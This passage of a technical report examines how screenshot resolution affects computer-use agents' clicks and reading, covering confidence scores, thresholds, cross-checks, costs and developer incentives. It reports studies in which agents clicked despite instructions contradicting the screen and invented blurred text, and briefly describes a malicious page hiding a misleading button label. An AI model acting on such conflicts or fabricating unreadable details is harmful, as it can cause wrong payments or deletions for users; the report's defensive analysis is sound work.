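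The AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro ranged from 0.63 for GTA1-7B to 0.82 for GUI-Actor-2VL-7B. Using 15 clicks instead of 10 helped little. In the PACE experiments, the same combined score reached only 0.68 to 0.80 on the three agents, so using multiple clicks doesn't necessarily give a better signal than the digits of a single answer.

Combining repeated answers can also make a click more accurate. Du, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, collected 64 answers for each target and chose the area where the most answers overlapped. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 19.8% to 24.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and that of OS-Atlas-Base-7B from 80.8% to 83.6% on ScreenSpot-V2. UGround-V1-7B didn't improve on ScreenSpot-V2, and InternVL3-8B got slightly worse on ScreenSpot-Pro. Du and colleagues note that voting can't help much when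 the model doesn't recognise the target.

The best evidence for commercial models comes from *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight methods that need only the model's answers. The table shows the AUROC of three of them on ScreenSpot-Pro. For stated confidence, it shows the better of two ways of asking the model.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
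|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.711 | 0.695 | 0.856 |
| Agreement between repeated clicks | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.733 |
| Agreement between altered images | 0.709 | 0.669 | 0.775 |

These scores are better than guessing but too low to be the only check before an agent makes a payment. They also vary by test. On OSWorld-G, a set of desktop screenshots, stated confidence scored 0.880 for Gemini and 0.549 for Sonnet. Sonnet and Gemini found only about 45% of the targets on ScreenSpot-V2, a low score for an easy benchmark, so some of their errors may have come from faulty coordinate conversion rather than poor vision.

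Kumar and colleagues also examined whether a method that works well on one model works well on another. The rankings of methods on a large open model and on the commercial models had an average correlation of just 0.08, so developers need to compare methods on the model they plan to use.

### Setting a threshold on held-out data

A score becomes a safeguard once the harness has a threshold for acting on it. SafeGround sets the threshold with tasks that have known answers and that the developer has kept apart for this purpose:

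1. The developer chooses the highest acceptable error rate among the clicks the agent makes.
2. For a possible threshold, the method counts how many held-out clicks pass and how many of those are wrong.
3. It calculates the highest true error rate that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing so few wrong clicks.
4. It keeps the loosest threshold for which this upper bound is within the acceptable rate.

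Suppose 200 held-out clicks pass the threshold and 10 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 8.3%. The threshold is acceptable if the developer allows 10% errors, but not if the limit is 5%.

Establishing a low error rate takes a lot of data. Even if every click that passes is correct, the developer needs 59 such clicks to bound the error rate at 5%, 299 for 1% and about 3,000 for 0.1%. The calculation assumes that the threshold was chosen in advance, so it is prudent to confirm the final threshold on a second set of held-out tasks.

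Sometimes no threshold makes an agent's clicks reliable enough. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the strictest limit for which Wang and colleagues report combined results allows 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong. GTA1-7B couldn't meet that limit, or even one of 42%. Such limits are far too loose for deleting files or spending money, but it is useful to learn before deployment that a model can't meet a stricter one.

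An agent can send clicks that fail the threshold to a stronger model instead of abandoning them. At the 34% limit, Holo1.5-7B with Gemini 3 Pro as its backup reached 58.7% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for Holo alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone.

The bound applies to the average over clicks similar to those in the held-out set, so an agent can meet a 5% limit overall and still miss a quarter of the smallest icons. A developer should set separate thresholds for risky actions and repeat the procedure after changing the model, the applications or the screenshot size.

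### Why confidence can stay high when detail is gone

Uncertainty scores work best when the model is split between several plausible answers, but lost detail often leaves only one. When resizing erases the tick from a checkbox, for example, the image shows an ordinary empty box with no sign that it was ticked.

The model can also guess unclear text from what it expects to see. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that models that read meaningful words correctly fail when meaningless strings replace them. An agent may therefore read a blurred label as the word that usually appears in that place, without showing any doubt. Training may also contribute to this lack of doubt, as *Know What You do not Know* (2025) suggests that training on human feedback rewards answers that sound confident.

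In the tests by Ferdous, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell by 77 percentage points between the clean and the darkest photographs, while its stated confidence fell by 3 points and its average token probability by 6 points. Under milder damage, the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions. In the darkest images the AUROC was 0.62, which was not significantly different from guessing at that sample size. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the model sees the image, because a confidence threshold would have let most of these errors through.

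The second model, SmolVLM, failed on the same dark images, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%. This is a problem for any design that uses a second model to approve the first one's clicks. Two models that each make errors 10% of the time are both wrong in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but they can both be wrong in up to 10% if they make errors whenever a detail is missing from the image. They may also agree on the wrong answer. In the *ConClick* data, when at least two models failed on an example, two or more usually chose the same wrong element.

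A second model is more useful if it receives a different image, such as a full-resolution capture of the area around the click.

### Comparing two views

To test directly whether the model's answer depends on image quality, the harness compares the answer from the full screenshot with one from a zoomed capture or a screenshot of a different size. For clicks, it converts both to screen coordinates and checks whether they fall on the same element. For text, it compares what the model read in each view.

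The second view has to contain detail that the first one lacks, so it can't be an enlarged copy of the shrunken screenshot. Even with a sharper view, agreement between the model's two answers is weak evidence that it hasn't confused similar icons, since a model that mistakes an archive icon for a delete icon will probably do so at any size.

When the two views give different readings, the zoomed one is usually more accurate for small text, but it may leave out context such as the name of a row. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check a wider crop rather than automatically accept the zoomed reading.

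The altered-image method in the table above is the nearest published test of this idea on commercial models. It compares the clicks a model returns for three slightly changed versions of a screenshot. The benchmark's standard tolerance treats clicks within 50 pixels of each other as the same, so it could miss a shift from one small button to the next. Checking whether the clicks hit the same element would avoid this. AdaGround and ScaleGuard, described earlier, also compare views, but for other purposes. AdaGround uses two crops to choose a click, and ScaleGuard compares image sizes to find hidden text.

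### Comparing the screenshot with another source

The accessibility tree and a web page's code don't lose detail when the harness shrinks the screenshot, so they are a good way to check what the model saw. OpenAI's sample program shows how this can work. The model has to open the pickup details for a parcel on a small web page, and the harness handles each click as follows:

1. It looks up the current position of the "Show pickup details" control in the page's code.
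2. It approves the action only if it is a plain left click inside that control's box.
3. Immediately before clicking, it looks up the position and tests the click again, in case the page has moved.
4. After the run, it checks in the page's code that the details are open. If they aren't, it reports an error, whatever the model's answer was.

Step 3 repeats the lookup because a model can take several seconds to answer. The repeated lookup still doesn't detect a pop-up that covers the control, since the control's box hasn't moved. Asking the browser which element is on top at the click point would catch most such cases.

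A second OpenAI example checks text as well as position. When the task is to create a visitor badge for Mira, the harness blocks the agent from typing any other name, or from typing her name in a different field. In the expense-form example, a similar check would have stopped the agent from typing 818.50 if the harness had received the correct amount from another source, such as the shop's electronic receipt.

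These programs have only one or two permitted actions. An agent that works across many applications needs a more general check, in which the harness looks up the element under the proposed click and compares its name with the model's stated target. This fails if the element has no name, as with most input controls in AndroidControl. It also fails if the name is misleading. For example, a malicious page can give a "Buy" button the hidden label "Cancel".

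Text recognition software can help when the tree is empty. It should read the original capture, because the shrunken screenshot would give it the same blurred letters the model gets. It won't identify icons that have no text.

### Why checking afterwards is not enough

The agent can also catch many misclicks by checking the result of each action. Anthropic suggests instructing Claude to take a screenshot after each step, state in one sentence what it shows and whether the step worked, and continue only after confirming success.

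When an action can't be undone, checking the next screenshot comes too late to prevent harm. The screenshot may show that the agent deleted the wrong file or sent the payment twice. If the agent emptied the recycle bin or sent an email by mistake, the screenshot may not show any error.

Batches create the same problem for actions that would otherwise be easy to correct. If Claude returns a click on "Delete" and a click on "Confirm" together, the harness can carry out both before Claude sees the confirmation dialog. Anthropic therefore advises that any human approval happen before each action, not once per batch. Developers can also turn off batches with a setting that limits Claude to one action at a time.

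The harness can use the rules for failed actions to refuse a risky click. It returns an error with the reason, such as "the element at this position is called Duplicate", and marks the remaining actions in the batch as not carried out. Claude then plans again with that information.

### Do agents decline when they should?

Agents rarely decline on their own when an instruction doesn't match the screen. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* with instructions such as clicking the red button when every visible button is blue. The correct response was to stop and report the conflict. The table shows how often three models did so, and how often they succeeded on ordinary instructions, with and without a prompt to first check whether the instruction was feasible.

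| Model | Stopped correctly | With the prompt | Ordinary tasks | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 48.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 42.2% | 69.7% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.4% | 36.6% | 77.4% | 76.6% |

The prompt helped a great deal with little downside, but all three models still failed to stop in more than half of the cases. Sometimes a model mentioned the conflict in its reasoning and clicked anyway. For open models, Huang and colleagues added a method that detects signs of a conflict in the model's internal activity and pushes the model towards stopping. With both this method and the prompt, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped correctly in 71.4% of cases and succeeded on 76.4% of ordinary tasks.

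*VenusBench-GD* (2025) also found that models tend to follow instructions that contradict the screen. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) reports that the best existing model declined 38.9% of the 54 impossible instructions in OSWorld-G, and several models declined none. MEGA-GUI's own checker, a model that judges only whether an instruction is feasible, declined 68.5% of them and wrongly rejected 3.3% of the feasible instructions.

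When impossible instructions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a checker's refusals wrong. If 10 of 1,000 instructions are impossible, a checker with these rates would catch about 7 of them and wrongly reject about 33 of the other 990. It therefore makes more sense for the agent to look more closely after a rejection than to end the task.

*Seeing is Believing?* (2025) similarly found that models often invent content when some of the text on invoices, identity cards or prescriptions is blurred or covered. Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Blind Compliance*, gave models 1,600 unanswerable questions about images with text. In some, the necessary text was blurred or hidden; in others, the question contained a false claim or left out information. GPT-5 noticed the problem in 15.4% of cases on its own and in 84.4% when told to check first. Instructions to check often made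 models reject valid questions more frequently too, although telling them to verify only if needed reduced this for some models.

The kind of image damage also affects whether models notice it. *Know What You do not Know* found that models were more likely to recognise heavy blur and refuse to answer than to recognise random noise, which they sometimes mistook for a pointillist painting.

These results, like those of *Know When to Zoom*, suggest that models are much better at reporting that they can't see something when the question raises that possibility. None of the studies varied the resolution of an agent's screenshots and measured how often it declined, so we can't use their rates to predict what an agent will do with a checkbox 5 pixels wide.

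### Applying the checks to a Delete button

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a file called "Draft 3", and the harness shrinks screenshots of the user's 4K screen to 1,280 by 720. In the file manager's toolbar, "Duplicate" and "Delete" are next to each other, with labels 12 pixels high. The model returns a click at (800, 60), which the harness converts to (2400, 180) on the screen, 16 pixels inside the left edge of the Delete button.

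The following procedure is a proposal that combines the checks above. Nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence.

| Step | In this example | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the action | Deleting may be permanent, so the harness applies its strictest limits | Proposal |
| Measure | The labels are 4 pixels high in the screenshot, and the Duplicate button starts about 5 pixels from the click | The calculation is exact, but each model needs its own tested limits |
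| Zoom | The harness captures the toolbar and the selected file at full resolution, and the model reads both | Zooming improves accuracy on crowded screens, but its value as a signal to stop is untested |
| Cross-check | The harness looks up the name of the element at (2400, 180) and the name of the selected file | OpenAI's samples use similar checks, without published error rates |
| Act, ask or stop | The harness compares the results with the user's instruction | Researchers have tested abstention on single clicks, but not this rule |
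| Check the result | The agent confirms that "Draft 3" is gone and the other files remain | Anthropic and OpenAI recommend checking results |

The harness should classify an action by what the click could hit as well as by what the model intends. Copying a file is harmless, but if the Copy button is next to Delete, a click that misses by a few pixels could delete the original. Any click near a Delete button therefore needs the strict checks.

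In the zoom step, the harness should ask the model to read the label at the chosen point without mentioning "Delete", because including the expected word makes it easier for the model to confirm it from a vague shape. Reading the file's name matters just as much, since an accurate click on Delete still does harm if the wrong file, such as "Draft 8", is selected.

If repeated clicks or token probabilities are available, the harness can also use them as a reason to doubt the click. They shouldn't overrule a label mismatch, because the model can be consistently wrong.

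The harness then chooses one of three responses:

- **Act** if the zoomed image and the accessibility tree both show "Delete" and "Draft 3". The harness looks up the button's position once more and sends the click on its own, not as part of a batch. If a confirmation dialog opens, it goes through the same checks.
- **Ask** if the sources disagree or the tree has no label for the button. The user should see the full-resolution capture with the file's name and the click marked, because people who supervise agents tend to look only at what the agent has selected.
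- **Stop** if the label remains unreadable and the user isn't available. The agent leaves the file where it is and reports which detail it couldn't confirm.

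## Choosing a resolution: cost against risk

A larger screenshot uses more tokens, takes more time and fills more of the model's context window, while a smaller one makes errors more likely. Developers can calculate the extra token cost closely from public prices, but they usually have to measure error rates.

### The price of 50 screenshots

The difference in cost for one image is small. On a high-resolution Claude model, a 1,280 by 720 screenshot uses 1,196 visual tokens and a 1,920 by 1,080 one uses 2,691. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so the smaller image costs about half a cent and the larger one about a cent.

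A long task costs much more than this suggests, because the harness normally resends the whole history with every request. In a 50-step task with one new screenshot per step, the model receives the first screenshot 50 times, the second 49 times, and so on, for a total of 1,275 images.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the part of the request it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. On Opus 5.5, writing tokens to the cache costs $5 per million and reading them back costs $0.20. If a task has *n* steps and each screenshot uses *T* tokens, the images cost:

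- without caching: *T* × input price × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2
- with caching: *T* × (write price × *n* + read price × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2)

The table applies these formulas to 50 steps. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 for input and $0.20 for cache reads, and the calculation assumes Anthropic's usual 25% surcharge for cache writes. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 for input, $12.50 for cache writes and $1 for cache reads.

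| Model | 1,280 × 720, no caching | 1,920 × 1,080, no caching | 1,280 × 720, cached | 1,920 × 1,080, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.10 | $13.72 | $0.59 | $1.33 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12.20 | $27.45 | $0.89 | $2.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14.08 | $31.21 | $2.04 | $4.53 |

Caching cuts the cost of the images by 85% to 93%, much more than the smaller screenshot does. A developer whose harness breaks the cache should therefore fix that before reducing the resolution.

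Images are only part of the cost. If Opus 5.5 also writes 300 tokens per step, and the request includes the roughly 4,500 tokens that define Anthropic's computer use tool, the whole task costs about $1.10 at the lower resolution and $1.84 at the higher one, with caching. The larger screenshots use 2.25 times as many tokens but raise the total cost by only about two-thirds.

Larger screenshots also fill the context window sooner. Opus 5.5's window holds 1 million tokens, enough for at most 371 screenshots at 1,920 by 1,080. It could fit 836 at 1,280 by 720, but Anthropic accepts at most 600 images per request.

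A long history can also raise the price per token. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a request with more than 272,000 input tokens costs twice the normal rate for input and cache and 1.5 times the normal rate for output. A 4K screenshot at "original" detail uses 9,792 tokens, so the images alone exceed that limit at the 28th step. Over 50 steps, the images cost about $29 with caching. Anthropic charges the same rate per token up to its full limit of a million tokens.

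### Where the time goes

A computer-use agent takes much longer to process its current and earlier screenshots than to capture a new one. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed Agent S2, running on GPT-4.1, on 37 desktop tasks. Depending on the application, planning the next step and reflecting on the last one took 75% to 94% of the time, while capturing screenshots took 1% to 4%. One 50-step task took over 40 minutes.

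Abhyankar and colleagues found that an agent's later steps took up to three times as long as early ones because each request included the screenshots and notes from every previous step. Most of the delay in planning and reflection came from processing this input rather than writing the answer. Larger screenshots should therefore slow an agent down, but the study didn't vary the resolution, and caching may reduce the effect on current models.

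Agent S2 used a separate, smaller model to find click positions. That model received only the current screenshot, and its work took 3% to 6% of the time. An agent built this way could probably send a sharp image to the small model and smaller images to the planner without much extra delay. But it could still misread an amount if only the planner reads the text.

Using the accessibility tree isn't always faster. In the same study, generating it took 3 to 26 seconds. In a test with one task per application, adding the tree to the screenshots increased the number of steps in five of nine applications and reduced it in three. The task in the image editor GIMP dropped from 49 steps to 17, but the spreadsheet task rose from 14 to the limit of 50.

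If a person is waiting, delay can cost more than tokens. At $30 an hour, one second of someone's time is worth 0.8 cents, slightly more than the extra cost of writing one larger screenshot to the cache on Opus 5.5. For a task that runs overnight, the delay may not matter.

### When a better image pays for itself

A better image is worth buying when:

reduction in the chance of error × cost of an error > extra cost of the image

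Writing the extra 1,495 tokens to the cache at $5 per million costs about $0.0075. If the larger screenshot lowered the chance of an error by 0.1 percentage points, a figure assumed here for illustration, it would save money on average when an error costs more than about $7.50.

This calculation leaves out the cost of resending the image. Over the 50-step task, the larger screenshots add an average of about $0.015 per step with caching, which raises the threshold to about $15. Without caching, they add about $0.15 per step and the threshold is about $150.

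Small reductions in the error rate are hard to measure. Showing reliably that errors fell from 1.0% to 0.9% would take about 150,000 independent steps at each resolution. It is often easier to estimate the cost of an error and calculate how large a reduction would justify the extra cost of the image. The costs below are illustrative, and the extra cost of the image is $0.015.

| Error | Cost | Reduction needed to pay for the image |
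|---|---|---|
| Scrolling too far, which takes one more step to fix | $0.02 | 75 percentage points |
| Opening the wrong window, which takes five steps to fix | $0.10 | 15 points |
| Entering a wrong amount that an employee later corrects | $20 | 0.075 points |
| Paying the wrong account | $500 | 0.003 points |

Hardly any improvement in the image could justify the expense for scrolling, but for the payment, the better image only has to prevent one error in about 33,000 payments. A developer can choose the higher resolution for the payment without knowing the precise error rate, if there is good reason to think the details are hard to see at the lower resolution.

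### How errors add up over a task

If every step must succeed and errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes about 61% (0.99⁵⁰) of 50-step tasks. Halving its error rate, so that it gets 99.5% of steps right, raises that to about 78%.

The same calculation gives a threshold for whole tasks. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.1% per step increases the completion rate by about 3 percentage points. The larger screenshots add $0.74 to the cost of the task on Opus 5.5, so they are worth using if a failed task costs more than about $24. This is higher than the $15 threshold for single errors because some of the errors that larger screenshots prevent occur in tasks that would have failed anyway from another error.

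Real errors aren't independent. Each of these agents gets 99% of its steps right on average:

| Where the errors occur | 50-step tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Every step has a 1% chance of error | 61% |
| One step, such as a tiny checkbox, has a 50% chance of error and the rest never fail | 50% |
| Half the tasks have a 2% chance of error per step and the other half have none | 68% |

In the second case, a sharper image on the other 49 steps would be wasted. In the third, the developer should find out which applications cause the errors and raise the resolution only there.

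The calculation also assumes that the agent never recovers from an error. If it notices and corrects 80% of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error falls to 0.2% per step, and it completes about 90% of the tasks. Recovery is less likely after a misread or a payment, so an agent with a high completion rate can still pose a serious risk of harm.

### Does low resolution save money?

A setting that saves tokens on each step can use more tokens overall if it causes more mistakes. In May 2026, Anthropic tested how much its Claude 4.6 models should reason before acting. The models used fewer output tokens in total with low reasoning effort than with no reasoning, because they made fewer mistakes and needed fewer retries. Low-resolution screenshots could similarly increase total token use by causing mistakes, but the test didn't cover resolution.

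Under the assumptions above, retries would have to be frequent to cancel the saving from the lower resolution. The 50-step task costs $1.10 at the lower resolution, and the agent would have to finish it in 34 steps at the higher resolution to match that cost.

Better images save money only if they greatly reduce the number of steps an agent takes. Abhyankar and colleagues compared 16 agents with the shortest sequences of actions that people had worked out for the same tasks, and found that the leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. At the low end of that range, an agent that takes 50 steps would still need about 36 if it wasted none. At the high end it would need only 19, so better images could save money, but only if poor vision caused much of the waste.

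The result is similar when the agent repeats whole tasks. If failed attempts do no harm and the agent retries until it succeeds, the average cost is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. To recover their extra cost, the larger screenshots would have to increase the success rate by two-thirds, for example from 50% to 84%. Opus 5.5 completes 87.2% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the desktop benchmark. If an agent had that success rate at low resolution, fewer retries couldn't recover the extra cost even if larger screenshots raised the rate to 100%.

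Low resolution usually saves tokens for a capable agent with working caching. The stronger reason to use larger screenshots is to prevent errors with worse consequences than a retry.

A developer could instead spend the same money on a stronger model. If Fable 5.2 writes as much as Opus 5.5 in the example, it costs about $1.80 at 1,280 by 720, slightly less than Opus 5.5 at 1,920 by 1,080. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, 2.1 points more than Opus 5.5. A stronger model may plan better, but it still can't see a tick that resizing has erased. The scores don't show how either model's performance changes with resolution, so a developer would have to test both options.

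### What the companies' advice would cost

Anthropic currently suggests about 1,280 by 720 pixels for desktop tasks, while OpenAI prefers full-size screenshots. Anthropic's general guide to images recommends shrinking them to save money when a task doesn't need the extra detail, but lists computer use among the tasks that can benefit from that detail.

On a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, following one company's advice uses about twice as many tokens as following the other's. On a 4K screen, it uses eight or nine times as many. Shrinking 4K screenshots to 1,600 by 900, one of OpenAI's suggested smaller sizes, would lower the image cost of a 50-step task on GPT-6 Astra from about $29 to $3.20 with caching.

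The scripts that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra can also save money, because combining several actions can reduce the number of screenshots without reducing their detail. But they carry the same risk as batches of actions.

Neither company's advice on screenshot size distinguishes between an agent that browses product pages and one that pays invoices.

### Three ways to set the resolution

The simplest policy is to use one resolution for every step. Another is to send small screenshots and let the model zoom in when it needs to. A third is to have the harness set the resolution according to the stakes, adding a sharp screenshot before any action that could do serious harm.

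The table compares them for the 50-step task on Opus 5.5 with caching. It assumes that each zoom or check needs a separate model call with 300 tokens of output. A zoomed image uses 1,196 tokens, and a full-resolution capture of a 1,200 by 800 dialog uses 1,247.

| Policy | Total cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1,280 × 720 | $1.10 | Small details may be missing at every step |
| Always 1,920 × 1,080 | $1.84 | Pays for detail on steps that don't need it |
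| 1,280 × 720 with 10 zooms | $1.41 | The model may not realise that it needs to zoom |
| 1,280 × 720 with 3 checks before risky actions | $1.19 | The harness may not recognise a risky action |

On a 4K screen, the larger fixed screenshot halves the width of every checkbox, so the dialog capture also shows more detail. Zooming costs less than using the larger fixed size until the agent zooms about 23 times in 50 steps. An agent that has to zoom that often probably needs larger screenshots or bigger controls.

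The last two policies work well together because the checks don't depend on the model detecting a problem. With 10 zooms and 3 checks, the task costs about $1.51, still less than using 1,920 by 1,080 throughout. A fixed low resolution with optional zooms and compulsory checks is therefore a sensible default on a large screen. A fixed resolution alone is a simpler choice when the screen is small enough to send at full size, or when no action in the task can do much harm.

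For the checks, the harness should add the sharp capture to the conversation and leave earlier screenshots unchanged. Replacing an earlier image changes the history, so the provider has to process everything after it again at the higher, uncached price. Keeping the full screenshots the same size also keeps the coordinate conversion constant.

A stakes-based policy needs a list of risky actions. OpenAI has published one for deciding when an agent should ask for permission:

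- **The user takes over** for the final step of changing a password or for bypassing a browser's security warning.
- **The agent asks immediately before** deleting data, sending messages, making payments, installing software or changing who has access to an account.
- **Approval in the original instruction is enough** for logging in, uploading files or renaming them.

The list concerns permission, but a harness could also use it to choose image quality. A full-resolution check would suit the second group and any upload where the wrong file could expose private data. Ordinary screenshots would usually be enough for scrolling and opening menus.

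Asking the user also has a cost. Twenty seconds of their attention is worth about 17 cents at $30 an hour. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, so if the user takes longer than that to reply at step 30, re-caching the earlier screenshots costs another 17 cents at 1,280 by 720. A sharp capture costs a few cents at most, including the extra call, so it makes sense to try that first when the only problem is an unreadable label. The agent still needs the user's approval for a payment they haven't authorised.

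### When the developer pays and the user suffers

Developers often pay for the tokens, while users suffer most of the harm from errors, so a developer who considers only their own costs will choose a resolution that is too low for the user.

Suppose the developer bears 5% of the cost of an average error through refunds and lost customers. If the larger screenshot costs an extra $0.015 and lowers the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, it benefits the developer only when an error costs more than $300. For the developer and user together, the threshold is $15. Errors that cost between $15 and $300 are therefore worth preventing, but the developer loses money by preventing them.

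This problem can be hard to see in average error rates. A lower resolution may make every task cheaper while causing one more wrong payment in every 10,000. The developer sees the saving immediately, but the user whose payment went wrong may have no way of knowing that screenshot size contributed.

A developer can correct the incentive by counting the user's full loss in the calculation, or by promising to refund losses from the agent's mistakes. The developer could also charge extra for more careful checking, but users who can't judge the risk may then choose the cheaper setting, so the basic service should include full-resolution checks before payments and deletions. Three checks per task cost about 9 cents in the example.

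Anthropic tells developers to inform users of the relevant risks and get their consent before enabling computer use. This helps users decide whether to use the agent, but it doesn't give the developer a financial reason to prevent errors. The user's consent also doesn't cover other people, such as a customer whose records the agent sends to the wrong address.

If users pay for the tokens themselves, the developer has less reason to save on images and may choose larger screenshots than the task needs. Users then pay for the images and also deal with the agent's mistakes, but they usually lack the error rates they would need to weigh one against the other. The developer could publish the cost and error rate at each available setting, with separate figures for actions that are hard to undo.
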